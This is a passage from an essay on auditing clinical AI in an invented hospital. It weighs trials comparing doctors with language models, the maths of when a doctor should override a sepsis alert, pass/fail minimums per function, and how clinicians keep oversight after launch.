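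The two Khoslas may have a financial interest in this future, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but not to dismiss the argument. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gives the argument some support. In the trial, 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, while those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap on written cases may now be larger.

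But in a written case, someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. The physicians may also have used the model badly. *Tool to Teammate*, a later trial prompted by that result, discusses their inexperience with prompting as a proposed explanation and examines how workflow design affects what doctors and AI do together. In the invented test, group A does slightly worse than the AI alone and group B does slightly better, though both use the same system. So "AI alone is better" is a claim about a particular task, system and way of working, and a hospital can test it.

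The same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on what physicians will be responsible for as AI takes on more work. According to TechTarget, it makes physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals and calls for them to help decide which tasks physicians must keep, though it does not aim to preserve every task they do today. This only partly answers the viewpoint, because it explains why someone should answer to the patient but not why a doctor's override would make a diagnosis more accurate. If doctors make good outputs worse in some task, their responsibility to patients is a reason to stop overriding the AI in that task.

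#### What it would mean for refusal

If the claim were true for a task, most refusals in that task would be mistakes, at least when all errors count equally, and the case for letting each doctor override each output would be weak. Pozzi and colleagues list three approaches to disagreement in the academic debate: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking a second person. A hospital could choose deference for one narrow, well-tested task without choosing it for everything.

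Errors seldom count equally, however. Suppose that overriding a true sepsis alert does *k* times as much harm as overriding a false one does good. Overriding then helps on balance only if the share of overrides that are right is above

*k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

This threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 91% when *k* is 10. About 85% of the hospital's alerts are false, so a doctor who dismissed alerts by tossing a coin would be right in about 85% of her dismissals, enough to meet the 50% threshold but not the 91% one. Doctors who examine their patients should do better than a coin, but the hospital has to measure how much better.

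Even if bedside overrides did more harm than good, the hospital would still need to allow other kinds of refusal of the AI's recommendations. A dying man may want comfort care only, even if the sepsis score is accurate. The system may also lack a crucial fact. If the summariser's half page had gone to software that chose antibiotics by itself, that software would also have missed the resistant bacterium, and no doctor or pharmacist would have been in a position to find it. A supporter of AI alone could fairly reply that software with the whole record would have had the culture result, and that tiredness wouldn't have affected it at two in the morning. The hospital would still have to check that the software had the whole record.

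Being able to stop a whole system, and having staff who could then take over, would become more important, because a faulty update can affect every patient in the hospital on the same day, while one doctor's blind spot affects her own patients. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists detected less without AI after a period of using it routinely. If this happens widely, the viewpoint's prediction will be partly self-fulfilling, because doctors who are out of practice will make worse overrides and be less able to work without the system.

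### Reaching a verdict on the two systems

The hospital now has results from five tests and some evidence on reliance, and somebody has to decide what stays switched on. Averaging the results can hide a serious failure. A system that scored 95% on four tests and zero on refusal would average 76%, even though nobody could stop it. To prevent an error, a doctor usually needs to do several of the things these tests measure. If she has a 70% chance each of recognising the system's role, finding the evidence in time and making her refusal take effect, and the three are independent, she will manage all three only about 34% of the time.

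It is safer to set a minimum for each test and require a pass on all five. The hospital should write the minimums down before it sees the results, and count anything it hasn't measured as a fail. It can meet a minimum in different ways. For example, the pharmacist's check of past cultures can provide the second opinion required for the summariser, but the hospital must still tell doctors about the six-month window.

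Minimums should be stricter when the stakes are higher, and the Geneva panel's ratings followed a similar pattern. In this example, the extra blood test is low-stakes, but the banner's advice, the ward list and the summary are high-stakes because each can delay or misdirect treatment for sepsis.

| Test | Low stakes | High stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known role | Staff name it in 80% of sampled cases | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 80% |
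| Reachable evidence | Staff can check it the same day | Staff can check the decisive facts before acting |
| Uncertainty and limits | Known limits appear on the screen | The same, with risks checked on local patients |
| Second opinion | Available the same day | Available before the decision, from someone who hasn't relied on the output |
| Effective refusal | 80% take effect in time | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 80% |

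Using the lower end of the interval keeps a high-stakes function from passing because of luck in a few cases. Doctors' refusals of the banner's advice took effect 114 times out of 120, so the true rate is probably at least 89%, which passes. Corrections to summaries took effect 24 times out of 30, which is exactly 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 63%, so the summary fails.

The hospital should judge each function in the role audit separately. One hypothetical verdict is that doctors can open the measurements behind the banner in time to check them.

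| Function | Role | Evidence | Limits | Second opinion | Refusal | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banner's advice | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail at night | Pass | Keep for 30 days while staff repair it |
| Ward list | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Not measured | Return to the old order |
| Automatic blood test | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Let a doctor order it |
| Half-page summary | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Hide it until staff repair it |

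Neither product passes, although both had very good accuracy figures at the start. The summary fails on evidence because it has no link to the older results, even though claim tracing found no contradictions. With little effort, staff could fix three of the summary's five failures by adding a line such as "covers the last six months of notes", a link to older results and the pharmacist's check. They would probably need the vendor's help to keep corrections from being lost in the next morning's rewrite.

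A strict rule like this can lead to deaths if it removes a system that works. During the staggered introduction, the alert appeared to speed up antibiotics by 12 minutes, and a banner without a percentage may well be better than no banner. This is why the banner gets 30 days and the ward list doesn't. Evidence of benefit can justify allowing time for repairs, with a named person responsible and a deadline. It should not justify a permanent exemption, because that would let success on one test offset failure on another.

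Risk remains during the 30 days, so the hospital should add temporary protections immediately. It could display "about 1 in 7 patients with this alert have sepsis" on the banner and have a second doctor on call for disagreements at night. If that doctor can't answer within the hour, the banner shouldn't recommend treatment at night, though it could still prompt someone to examine the patient.

The hospital should also judge whether its doctors are right when they reject the AI's advice. If fewer than half of their refusals are right, a working override button is not enough, and if they accept nearly all the advice, passing the other tests may have little effect. The hospital should therefore repeat the exercise with old cases whenever it changes how an output appears.

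### Oversight after the launch

A verdict applies to one version of a system, with one group of patients and staff. In the Shaked trial, use fell by more than half within four weeks. Doctors' refusals can also become less frequent, and a vendor can change a model without anybody on the ward noticing.

Few hospitals seem to describe how clinicians oversee AI systems after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and early testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system once it was in use. Yesil claims in the title and opening that oversight ends when the software goes live, but the review can't show that, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention.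 The review is also small. Even a random sample of 12 studies might include none that report formal oversight when up to about 22% of all such studies do.

The finding is still worrying, because readers would expect a study of a deployment to describe such an arrangement. The review team published a six-point checklist that runs from the first design to maintenance after launch.

For the invented hospital, a full repeat every six months is a reasonable start. Some events should bring the date forward:

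- the vendor updates the model, or the hospital changes an alert threshold
- IT staff connect an output to another screen or an order
- the hospital begins to treat a new group of patients
- the number of refusals halves, or use of the tool does
- a patient comes to harm and staff suspect that an output played a part

Between full audits, a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist could together review ten alerts and ten summaries a month. At 15 minutes an item, this would take each of them five hours. They should choose the items at random and include patients who had no alert, or they will see only the problems that somebody has already reported. They also need the power to restrict a function the same day, because a committee that can only recommend changes may leave a dangerous order in place until its next meeting.

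The approval should expire on the date of the next audit. If nobody has repeated the tests by then, the automatic functions stop and the advice goes back to a trial on a few wards. This gives managers who want to keep the software a reason to find time for the audit. The hospital must rehearse these changes beforehand, since an unprepared shutdown could be more dangerous than a late audit.
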